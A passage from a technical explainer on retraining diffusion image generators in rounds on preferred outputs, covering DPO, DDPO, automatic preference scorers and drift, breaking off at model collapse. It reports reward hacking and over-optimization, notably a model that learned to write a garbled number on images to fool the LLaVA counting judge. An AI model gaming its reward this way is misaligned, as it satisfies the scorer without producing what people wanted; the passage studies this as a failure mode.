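# Retraining a diffusion model in rounds on the outputs people prefer

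## What it means to retrain an image generator on preferred outputs

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, a stage called pretraining. They can then improve it using its own outputs. The generator makes several candidate images, a judge picks the better ones, and the developers train the generator on those picks. The new version then makes the next batch. The judge can be a person, another model, or the generator itself. Picking the images is called curation, and one pass through the whole cycle is a round.

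Researchers have not settled on a name for the procedure, which they call online preference tuning, iterative self-training or, in more theoretical work, self-consuming loops with curated data. The names reflect different concerns. People who tune generators want pictures that users like better, while people who study self-consumption worry about model collapse and drift. Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety in a model that trains repeatedly on generated data. Drift is the slow movement of the outputs away from the original data or from what the judges wanted.

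### How a diffusion model learns and draws

The generators at issue are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The basic recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who showed that such models could produce high-quality pictures. A training step starts from a clean image $x_0$. The program picks a random noise level $t$ between 1 and 1,000, draws random Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, and mixes the two:

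$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises, so a low level adds a little grain and the highest level leaves practically nothing of the picture. The network receives the noisy image and the level, and has to predict the noise. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, noise levels and draws of noise:

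$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2$$

Training the network to predict noise is ordinary regression. The network can't recover the exact noise from one noisy picture, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, explains that the loss doesn't require it to. The best prediction is the average of all the noises that could have produced that picture, and this average gives the direction in which to clean the picture up.

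The program starts each new image from pure random noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise and the program subtracts a portion of it. The program then adds a little new noise, except at the last step, which leaves a clean image. A text-to-image model also receives the prompt, encoded as numbers, as an extra input during both training and drawing. The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different picture, and this is how each round gets its candidates. Many current generators instead predict velocity, a related quantity that combines the noise and the clean image. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tunes the recent models FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4 using velocity prediction.

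Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Changing every weight takes a lot of memory, and each tuned version is as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids both costs. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original weight matrix $W_0$ and train only a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here $B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, $B$ has 4 columns and $A$ has 4 rows, so the addition has 8,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. $B$ starts at zero, so the tuned model begins as an exact copy of the original. On the language model GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and training memory by a factor of about three. The method suits retraining in rounds because the developer can store each round's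 addition as a small file and subtract it if the round went badly.

### The steps of a round

With these parts in place, one round runs as follows.

1. Choose the prompts.
2. Let the current model generate K candidates for each prompt from different starting noises. K is the pool size.
3. Record the judge's choices. These may be a single favourite, a winner and a loser, a full ranking, or a mark for each image.
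4. Build the training set from the chosen images and their prompts, with or without the rejected images and with or without original data.
5. Update the model's weights on that set.
6. Test the new model on prompts that the training did not use, for variety as well as for quality.
7. Go back to step 1 or 2 with the new model.

In *Generating on Generated*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give a fully automatic example using Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available generator. They started with 172,000 prompts from Lexica, a website where users share generated images, and kept 40,000 after filtering for clarity, specificity and diversity. In each of eight rounds, the model generated images for 5,000 prompts, and automatic measures of quality selected 300 of them as the training set.

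A round can also happen without anybody planning it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, a commercial generator that produces four images for each prompt and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged images, so anyone who later trains a generator on it is training on the images users preferred.

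Procedures that fit the seven steps can differ a good deal, in ways that affect the results after many rounds. The most obvious difference is the judge, and another is how rejected images are used. In the setting that Ferbach and colleagues analyse, the next model trains only on the winning images. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, so the model also learns what to avoid.

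Besides chosen outputs, the training set can include reference data, which is either real images or samples from the initial model. Ferbach and colleagues describe the mixture with a number $\lambda$. The curated share, which is the fraction of the data made up of chosen outputs, is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, and the remaining $1/(1+\lambda)$ is reference data. The curated share is one half when $\lambda = 1$ and three quarters when $\lambda = 3$. In the limit of infinite $\lambda$, the model trains only on its own chosen outputs.

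Finally, the update in step 5 can start from the last round's weights or from the original pretrained ones. Zhang and colleagues continue from the last model. Restarting from the original removes any damage accumulated in the weights, but not damage already present in the training images, because the last model generated them.

### From choices to rewards

To reason about repeated choosing one needs a rule that links the choices to something underneath them. Most of this literature uses the same rule. Suppose every image $x$ has a reward $r(x)$, a number that stands for how much the judge likes it. Nobody observes this number directly; it can only be inferred from choices. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the judge prefers $x_1$ to $x_2$:

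$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \frac{e^{r(x_1)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + e^{r(x_2)}}$$

The choice between two images depends only on the gap between their rewards. If the gap is zero, each is equally likely to be chosen. If it is ln 3, about 1.1, the better image has three times the weight of the other and is chosen 75% of the time. For a larger pool, Ferbach and colleagues divide each image's $e^{r}$ by the sum over all K candidates. In a pool of four, an image that stands ln 3 above three equal rivals is therefore chosen half the time. Otherwise a weaker image enters the training set, so the set contains some noise even when the judge's taste is perfectly steady.

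The model places all images on a single scale, which limits the preferences it can represent. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, object that human preferences can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and that no set of rewards can reproduce one. A cycle can arise even when each judge is consistent. If one person ranks three images A, B, C, a second B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Fitting a single reward to a crowd's pooled choices assumes that such cases are rare enough to ignore.

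### How far the model has moved

A model that trains on its own favourites will change, and one wants to know by how much. The usual yardstick is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

To compute the divergence, we draw images from the new model $p$, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each one is under $p$ than under the old model $q$, and average the results. Suppose a generator answers some prompt with photographs half of the time and drawings the other half. If tuning doesn't change the split, the divergence is zero. If photographs rise to 90%, it is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If drawings vanish, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. The divergence doesn't measure whether the change was an improvement.

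The old model in this comparison is the reference model, a frozen earlier copy. Developers also use it to limit how far the new model can drift. *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, by Wallace, Dang and colleagues, adopts a standard objective from work on language models, which is to maximize the average reward minus $\beta$ times the model's KL divergence from the reference. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference to increase its reward. The exact divergence is impractical to compute for a diffusion model, because it would require summing over every denoising path that could lead to the same picture. Wallace and colleagues instead use an upper bound computed over the whole path.

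Retraining in rounds, unlike a single tuning run, requires choosing which earlier copy of the model to use as the reference. If each round limits only the distance from the previous round's model, many small changes can add up to a large one. The method of Hu, Bai and colleagues therefore uses both the previous model and the original as references. Staying close to the previous model makes the updates steadier, and staying close to the original guards against reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without producing what people wanted.

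### Fixed comparisons and fresh ones

In much of what people call preference tuning, the developer trains only once, on a fixed set of comparisons. The best-known set for images is Pick-a-Pic, which Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected through a public web application. A user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the loser with a newly generated image, and the user chooses again. The volunteers came through social media, had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account, and lost access if they judged implausibly fast. The version used in the paper's experiments has 583,747 training comparisons on 37,523 prompts from 4,375 users.

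The clicks did not change the weights of the generators behind the page, which were Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and early variants of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). The process only resembled a round of retraining, in that people chose among candidates and then saw new ones.

Wallace and colleagues used a later version, with 851,293 pairs on 58,960 prompts after ties were removed, to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL 1.0. On one standard list of prompts, paid raters voting in panels of five preferred the tuned SDXL's images to those of the untuned model 70% of the time. One-off tuning is therefore a serious alternative to rounds. Its weakness is that the model learns from comparisons between pictures made by other or older generators. *SAIL* (2026) describes how the changing model's outputs diverge further and further from the static data, which still contains mistakes the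 model has unlearned and lacks the new ones it has picked up. The age of the data makes this worse. *FestDPO* (2026) still lists the same 851,293 pairs among its datasets, three years after the generators that made them were new.

*FABRIC* (von Rütte, Fedele and colleagues, 2023) uses rounds of feedback without retraining the generator. The user marks images as liked or disliked, and the program feeds these images into the network's attention layers while generating the next batch. This moves the new images towards the user's taste, but the generator behaves exactly as it did before if the marked images are removed.

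### Automatic scorers

People are slow and expensive judges, so most experiments with many rounds use an automatic scorer, a model trained on human choices to predict which image people would prefer. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on Pick-a-Pic. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2, and *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scorer of the same name. An older kind of scorer, the aesthetic predictor, rates an image's beauty. The most widely used one comes from LAION, a non-profit that compiles open image datasets, and *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how LAION's founder made it.

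| Scorer | Whose judgments | Amount | Images judged | Sees the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Volunteers using the Pick-a-Pic site | 583,747 comparisons | Three families of Stable Diffusion models | Yes |
| HPSv2 | 57 hired annotators and checkers | 645,090 comparisons for training, 153,000 for testing | Four generators and real photographs in training, nine generators in testing | Yes |
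| ImageReward | Trained annotators, recruited through a data-labelling company | 136,892 comparisons on 8,878 prompts | Images that users had made with Stable Diffusion | Yes |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Members of a photography contest site, and AI enthusiasts | Ratings of 428,632 images | About 60% photographs, 34% generated images, 6% pictures from a set on logos | No |

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward work alike. Each starts from a network that already relates images to text (CLIP for PickScore and HPSv2, BLIP for ImageReward) and is trained so that the difference between two images' scores predicts which one a person chose, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The comparison counts somewhat overstate the amount of independent human judgment behind these models. For example, HPSv2's training comparisons come from 107,515 groups of four images, each ranked by one annotator, and each ranking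 yields six comparisons.

Kirstain and colleagues report that PickScore predicts people's preferences with 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for human experts, and call the result superhuman. Those experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. The result therefore shows that PickScore predicts a stranger's taste slightly better than another stranger does. Random guessing scores 56.8% on this test, which gives half marks for ties.

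Accuracy also depends heavily on which pictures are being compared. The LAION predictor does no better than chance on Pick-a-Pic, yet reaches 76.8% on the test set of Wu and colleagues. PickScore gets 79.8% there and 62.9% on ImageReward's test set. A likely reason is that the test set of Wu and colleagues compares images from good generators with images from poor ones, which makes many choices easy. Their annotators agreed with one another 93% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but only 65% of the time when comparing it with version 1.4. In a retraining loop, all the candidates for a prompt usually come from one model, which makes them harder to tell apart, so a headline accuracy of 80% overstates how well a predictor will do there.

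The scorers also give conflicting ratings. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) compares images picked by a selection method with ordinary output. For the best version of the method, HPSv2 rated the picked image higher on 58% of prompts, but HPSv2 and ImageReward both did so on only 30%. In one case, the method's image correctly showed the four dogs in the prompt, and HPSv2 ranked it first while ImageReward ranked it last.

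Aesthetic predictors are the least direct measure of what a user wants. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that they score the image alone, so they cannot tell whether an attractive picture follows the prompt. They also reflect the taste of their raters. Among the generated images in the LAION predictor's training data, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings. When Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor over a large archive of paintings, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, passed 6.5, a common research threshold for high quality, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) finds a different bias, towards anime and casual snapshots, though it used a small set of pictures chosen to expose biases. The audit by Taylor and colleagues covers some 330,000 artworks and deserves more weight on the bias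 towards realism, but it did not test anime, and both findings may well be right.

Newer scorers are trained on data from more people and more generators. HPSv3, the successor to HPSv2, uses about a million comparisons, according to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026). Ban and colleagues trained theirs on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where users compare the outputs of competing models, covering more than 100 generators. The larger datasets have not made scorers a substitute for human judgment. When Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev to score higher on either their own scorer or PickScore, the scores kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then fell. This is over-optimization, in which tuning keeps raising the scores after the images have stopped getting better for people.

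## How chosen images change the model's weights

After a judge chooses among the candidates, the developer uses the choices to update the model's weights. Most work on image generators uses one of three rules. Supervised training treats the chosen images as ordinary training images. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses the rejected images. Policy gradient methods adjust the denoising steps that led to each image, according to how good the final image was. The same choices can change a model differently under different rules, so whether the model drifts depends partly on the rule.

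### Training on the winners

The simplest rule is to keep the winners, discard everything else and carry on with the pretraining recipe. The loss is still the squared error in predicting the noise. A developer who has rewards as well as choices can also give each generated image a weight $w$, and can mix in original data:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[w(x_0)\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\big] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}\big[\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\big]$$

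Plain training on chosen images sets $w$ to 1 for those images and 0 for the rest. The constant $\eta$ controls how much the original data count.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, tried an early form of this. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 27,528 images from about 2,700 simple prompts that specified a number of objects, a colour or a background. Labellers marked each image good or bad, depending on whether it matched its prompt. The researchers then trained a small network to predict the marks and used its predictions as the weights in the loss. A bad image got a weight near zero, so it had little influence, but the loss did not steer the model away from it. They tuned the generator once, on the labelled images, 16,000 unlabelled ones and 625,000 pictures from a LAION dataset.

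Nine raters then compared the tuned and untuned models on each of 120 prompts. Half of the tuned model's samples won at least seven of the nine votes for matching the prompt. The untuned model did slightly better on image quality, 15% to 10%. Some of the tuned model's images were oversaturated, and it sometimes produced less varied images for the same prompt.

The original data limited this damage. Lee and colleagues measured it with FID, a statistical distance between generated images and real photographs, where lower is better. The untuned model scored 13.97. Training only on the labelled images raised it to 26.59, adding the unlabelled ones lowered it to 21.02, and adding the LAION pictures lowered it further to 16.76. The average predicted reward was 0.79 with or without the LAION pictures.

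Lee and colleagues also tried selection without retraining. The untuned model made 16 images for each prompt, and the small network picked the best four. The tuned model's images beat these on matching the prompt, 20% to 10%, but lost on quality, 3% to 20%. Much of the benefit was therefore available without changing the weights, but this required generating four times as many images for every request.

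In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) repeated weighted training over many rounds, each with 10,000 new images. One version weighted images by the exponential of their reward, and another kept only the top tenth for each prompt. The two performed about equally well. Splitting the same number of images into more, shorter rounds improved the results up to a point, then made them worse.

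Most generators use classifier-free guidance, in which the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the program combines the two predictions by amplifying their difference by a fixed factor. When the researchers trained only the prediction that uses the prompt, the first round went normally, but the images deteriorated rapidly in later rounds. They suspect that the fixed factor no longer suited the changed network, so each round produced worse training images for the next. Training the combined prediction solved the problem.

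### DPO: from rewards to pairs

DPO comes from work on language models. It starts from the KL-limited objective that Wallace and colleagues adopt for images, written here for a single prompt:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

This problem has an exact solution:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

The number $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective can be written as $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p^*) + \beta\log Z$. The second term does not depend on $p$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $p$ equals $p^*$, so the model $p^*$ maximizes the objective.

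Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with photographs half the time and drawings the other half, and the reward for photographs is ln 3 higher. With $\beta = 1$, the best model produces photographs 75% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the reward gap has twice the effect, and the share rises to 90%.

The solution also explains the exponential weights that Black and colleagues tried. Images drawn from the reference model and weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$ follow $p^*$, so training that maximized their exact weighted likelihood would find the best model. However, as Black and colleagues point out, the denoising loss only bounds the likelihood, so in practice the weighted method solves the problem very approximately.

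DPO turns the solution around to express the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \beta\log Z$$

Nobody can compute $Z$, because it is a sum over every possible image. Fortunately, the Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards. Both images answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z$, and it cancels. Write $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The Bradley-Terry probability that the winner $x^w$ beats the loser $x^l$ is then $\sigma(r(x^w) - r(x^l))$. Substituting the formula for the reward, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the choices people made, gives the loss, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives in the same steps:

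$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l)}\right)\right]$$

The rewards have disappeared from the formula. The developer needs only pairs of images, the current model and the reference model.

### Denoising errors in place of likelihoods

A language model can compute the probability of a text exactly. For an image, the number of possible denoising paths rules this out, so Wallace and colleagues apply the argument to whole paths. Each step on a path is a draw from a Gaussian distribution whose mean $\mu$ comes from the network and whose spread $s_t$ is fixed. For two Gaussians with the same spread, the log-ratio of probabilities is a difference of squared distances:

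$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)} = \frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 - \lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\rVert^2}{2s_t^2}$$

The program computes each mean from the noisy image and the predicted noise, so the distances reduce to errors in predicting noise, as *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains. A likelihood ratio then compares how well the two models denoise the same picture.

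Two approximations make this practical. The program doesn't know the path that produced a stored image, so it adds noise to the finished image in the usual way. It also tests one random noise level at a time instead of the whole path, which gives an upper bound on the loss. Write $\Delta^w$ for the current model's squared error on the winner minus the reference model's, and $\Delta^l$ for the same difference on the loser. The loss is then:

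$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(-B\,(\Delta^w - \Delta^l)\big)\big]$$

The multiplier $B$ combines $\beta$ with the number of denoising steps and a weight for the noise level. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives 2,500 as an example value. Hu and colleagues call $-\Delta$ the implicit reward of an image. It is positive when the current model denoises the image better than the reference model does.

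One training step goes like this:

1. Take a prompt with its winner and loser.
2. Draw one noise level and one pattern of noise, and add the noise to both images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same pattern for both because this makes the comparison less random.
3. Run the current model and the reference model on both noisy images, which takes four predictions.
4. Compute the errors and the loss.
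5. Adjust the current model's weights and leave the reference alone.

A single run on the fixed Pick-a-Pic pairs produced strong results. Wallace and colleagues also compared the tuned SDXL with two closed systems, both from 2023. Salesforce's *Aligning Diffusion Models to Human Preferences* reports that the untuned SDXL beat Midjourney 5.1 on 42% of 346 prompts and the tuned version on 51%, which is indistinguishable from a tie with so few prompts. Against Meta's Emu, on 200 prompts, the share rose from 39% to 46%. The tuning removed most of a clear gap without using any new images from the model itself.

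### A low loss can hide a worse model

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between $\Delta^w$ and $\Delta^l$. It contains no term for the model's absolute denoising error on the winner. Suppose $B = 2{,}500$ and the reference model has an error of 0.100 on both images. The current model starts as a copy of the reference, so it has the same errors.

| | Winner's error | Loser's error | $-B(\Delta^w-\Delta^l)$ | Implied preference for the winner | Loss |
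|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| The winner improves | 0.098 | 0.100 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |
| Both get worse | 0.105 | 0.110 | 12.5 | 0.999996 | 0.000004 |

In the second row, the winner's error has fallen by 2%. Because the multiplier is so large, the implied preference for the winner is already $\sigma(5)$, or about 0.993. In the third row, the winner's error has risen by 0.005 and the loser's by 0.010. The model fits both images worse than it did before training, yet its loss is about 1,800 times lower than in the second row.

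Further training on this pair would repair almost none of the damage. Li and colleagues show that each update lowers the winner's error and raises the loser's, with both changes multiplied by $B\,\sigma(B(\Delta^w-\Delta^l))$. This multiplier is 1,250 at the start, about 17 in the second row and about 0.009 in the third.

A model can reach the third row because the two images share a prompt and often look alike, so a weight change that raises the error on one tends to raise it on the other. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the winner's and loser's errors, the directions in weight space in which each error rises fastest. To a first approximation, a small update changes the winner's error in proportion to $-(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l)$. Suppose the loser's gradient is twice as long as the winner's and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Then $g_w\cdot g_l$ is 1.6 times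 $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, so the expression in parentheses is negative and the update raises the winner's error.

Fu and colleagues observed this when they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic. The gap between winner and loser widened as intended, but the errors on both rose. In longer runs, HPSv2 and PickScore scores rose early and then levelled off or fell, and the images developed oversaturated colours and odd textures. DPO has the same weakness in language models, so the approximations in the diffusion version are probably not the root cause. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites many studies in which DPO lowered the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers.

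Training can cause drift by making both the winner and the loser less likely. Probabilities add up to one, so other images must become more likely, and nobody has compared those. In a retraining loop, they become the next round's candidates. The judge can reject the bad ones only if the pool also contains something better. The loss doesn't reveal this problem, so the developer should also track the winner's error separately.

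To fix this, Fu and colleagues shrink the loser's gradient whenever it would raise the winner's error. In the example above, they would multiply it by at most 1/1.6, or 0.625. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raised the average scores on two automatic metrics, PickScore from 0.2131 to 0.2174 and ImageReward from 0.17 to 0.62. But training on the winners alone reached 0.2168 and 0.66, so the modified DPO was not clearly better than ignoring the losers on this model.

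Li and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that the multiplier fades too early, before the model has refined fine details. They replace the sigmoid with a straight line that never quite falls to zero. Their version scored higher than standard DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (a PickScore of 0.2177 against 0.2119) and slightly higher on SDXL, but setting the multiplier's minimum too high led to over-optimization. The two diagnoses are compatible, because a model can stop learning from some pairs while others keep damaging it.

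### Policy gradients: reinforcing the steps

Policy gradients are reinforcement learning methods in which a program tries actions and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Black and colleagues apply them to diffusion models in a method called denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). At each step, the model takes in the prompt, the noise level and the current noisy image, and its action is to produce the next, slightly cleaner image. Only the last action receives a reward, which is the reward for the finished image.

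This view avoids the likelihood problem. The probability of a finished image remains out of reach, but the probability of a single step is a Gaussian that the program can compute exactly. The gradient of the average reward is:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(x_0)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\; r(x_0)\right]$$

Each term in the sum is the change of weights that would make one step more likely, multiplied by the reward of the finished image. At every step, the program adds random noise to the mean that the network predicts. The update moves that mean towards the noisy result if the finished image turns out well, and away from it if the image turns out badly. One image gives very little evidence about which of its steps mattered, so the method averages over many images.

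Whether an image counts as good or bad depends on the other images for the same prompt. Black and colleagues subtract the prompt's average reward from each image's reward and divide by the prompt's standard deviation. Four images with scores of 5.0, 5.2, 5.4 and 6.4 would get about −0.93, −0.56, −0.19 and +1.67. The first three serve as rejected images, even though their original scores were all positive.

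A round of DDPO is short:

1. Generate 256 images with the current model, in 50 denoising steps each, and save every intermediate image.
2. Obtain a reward for each finished image.
3. Split the images into four batches and update the weights once with each.
4. Discard the images and generate new ones.

After the first of the four updates, the current model is no longer exactly the one that generated the images. To correct for this, Black and colleagues multiply each term by the ratio of the step's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. They also clip the ratio, so that changing a step's probability by more than 0.01% in the rewarded direction brings no further benefit.

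The reward can be any score that a person or program gives a finished image, because the gradient never passes through the scorer. Black and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce large or small JPEG files, to score highly on the LAION aesthetic predictor, and to match prompts according to LLaVA, a model that describes images in words. On file size and aesthetics, DDPO reached higher rewards than weighted training for the same number of scored images. The aesthetic score for the prompt "wolf" rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 scored images, or about 78 rounds of 256 images.

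The images also changed in ways nobody had requested. Tuning for aesthetics turned natural-looking images into artistic drawings. Tuning for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" made nearly all the images more cartoon-like, perhaps because such scenes are more often drawings than photographs in the pretraining data. Training for too long caused over-optimization. The model tuned for large files eventually produced pure noise. Another, rewarded for showing the right number of animals, learned to write a garbled number on the picture, which LLaVA mistook for the correct count. Black and colleagues looked at the images and chose the last version before they declined, so their examples show what DDPO can achieve when a person decides when to stop.

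The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) also covers group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each candidate with others for the same prompt and was first developed for language models. Some methods combine these approaches. According to *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025), D3PO applies the DPO loss to single denoising steps. *HERO* (2024) builds on DDPO's clipped update to learn from human feedback.

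### Comparing the three rules

| | Training on winners | DPO | Policy gradients (DDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected images | Little or no influence | The model learns to denoise them worse | The steps behind them become less likely |
| Networks in memory | The model | The model and the reference | The model, plus any automatic scorer |
| Images used | 27,528 labelled (Lee and colleagues); 10,000 per round (Black and colleagues) | 851,293 stored pairs (Wallace and colleagues) | 256 per round, about 50,000 in all (Black and colleagues) |
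| Limit on movement | None built in; original data can help | Strength of the penalty $\beta$, relative to the reference | A clip on each round's updates, none on the total |

The value of rejected images depends on where the pairs come from. Li and colleagues trained two models on only the winning images in Pick-a-Pic. This plain training raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's PickScore from 0.2075 to 0.2137, while standard DPO raised it to 0.2119. Plain training lowered SDXL's score from 0.2229 to 0.2171, while DPO raised it to 0.2271. Many of the images came from models weaker than SDXL, so training on even the winners made its output more like theirs. DPO suffers less from this because it learns from the difference between the images in a pair. The problem should be much smaller in a retraining loop, where the current model makes all the candidates and the winners are among its better images.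 Results from fixed datasets therefore probably exaggerate DPO's advantage over plain training in such a loop.

The reference model takes up a modest amount of extra memory. In Fu and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, standard DPO needed 57.0 gigabytes and 183 seconds per update, against 53.8 gigabytes and 162 seconds for MaPO, a related method without a reference. LoRA makes the extra copy unnecessary, since switching off the small trained addition recovers the original model. DDPO also keeps fewer models in memory than the usual method for language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists four for that method, including a reference and a network that estimates future reward. Black and colleagues ran DDPO without a reference and replaced the estimating network with a running average for each prompt.

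Generating images is the most compute-intensive part of this method, because each image takes 50 steps and is used in only one round. DPO on stored pairs avoids this generation, but DPO in rounds needs new candidate images. SAIL and SPIN-Diffusion, for example, create new pairs from the model's own images in each round without asking people for new votes.

The table lists how many images the researchers used, and the minimum may be far lower. The numbers still show why the choice of judge and the choice of rule are connected. A person who spent five seconds on each image would need about 70 hours to score the 50,000 images for DDPO. An automatic scorer can score them during training, but a model that trains against it for that long has many chances to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

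None of the rules reliably keeps a model close to where it started. Weighted training relies on the original data for this. DPO includes the penalty $\beta$ in its derivation, but the loss applies it only to the images in the training pairs, and the third row of the worked example satisfies it easily. DDPO's clip limits how far the model can move between one batch of images and the next, but dozens of small moves can still add up to a model that produces pure noise. A developer can add a KL penalty to the reward. Black and colleagues doubted that this would help much more than stopping early, citing work on language models. Their comparison with DPOK, a similar method that has such a penalty, is inconclusive. DDPO reached higher ImageReward scores without the penalty, but on one of the four prompts the LAION score began to fall before 25,000 images had been scored.

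The speed at which the reference moves also matters. Li and colleagues replaced the fixed reference with a running average of the model's own recent weights. The best results came from an average that kept 99.5% of its old value at each update and so trailed the model by roughly 200 updates. When the average kept only 90% or 99%, it followed the model so closely that the results were worse than with a fixed reference. A similar trade-off applies to a loop that resets the reference to the latest model after every round, where the length of the round sets the delay.

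### Feedback that leaves the weights alone

FABRIC leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies feedback only during drawing. The program adds noise to each liked or disliked image, runs it through the network and stores the results from the attention layers, which relate each part of a picture to the other parts. When the program draws a new image, it adds the stored results to the same layers, so the new image can borrow features from the old ones. The network makes one prediction with the prompt and the liked images, and another with the disliked images and no prompt. Guidance then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Von Rütte and colleagues got the best results when they applied the feedback only in the first half of the denoising steps. The extra pass through the network roughly doubles the drawing time.

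One test of FABRIC, which guides a generator with liked and disliked images but leaves its weights fixed, simulated three rounds of feedback on 1,000 prompts. The program drew four images at a time, and an automatic scorer marked the best as liked and the worst as disliked. From the second round on, the average, best and worst PickScore in each batch were all higher than without feedback. In a second test, the simulated user chose whichever image came closest to a target picture. The results moved towards the target, but the variety within each batch fell drastically. Repeated choosing can therefore narrow a generator's output even when its weights don't change. A FABRIC user can undo this by clearing the marked images, but a retrained model stays narrow until the developer restores an earlier version or trains it again.

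## Experiments that retrain a model on its own outputs without selection

A model retrained on its own images can lose variety over many rounds even when nobody chooses among them. To isolate a judge's effect, researchers therefore need to compare against a loop in which the developer trains on everything the model produces, or on a random sample of it. Researchers have studied such loops since about 2023, mostly because they worried generated pictures and text on the web would end up in the training data of later models.

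### Why an unselected loop degrades

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) attribute the decline to errors that add up from round to round. These errors arise because finite samples miss rare cases, the network cannot represent the data exactly, and training does not find the best possible weights.

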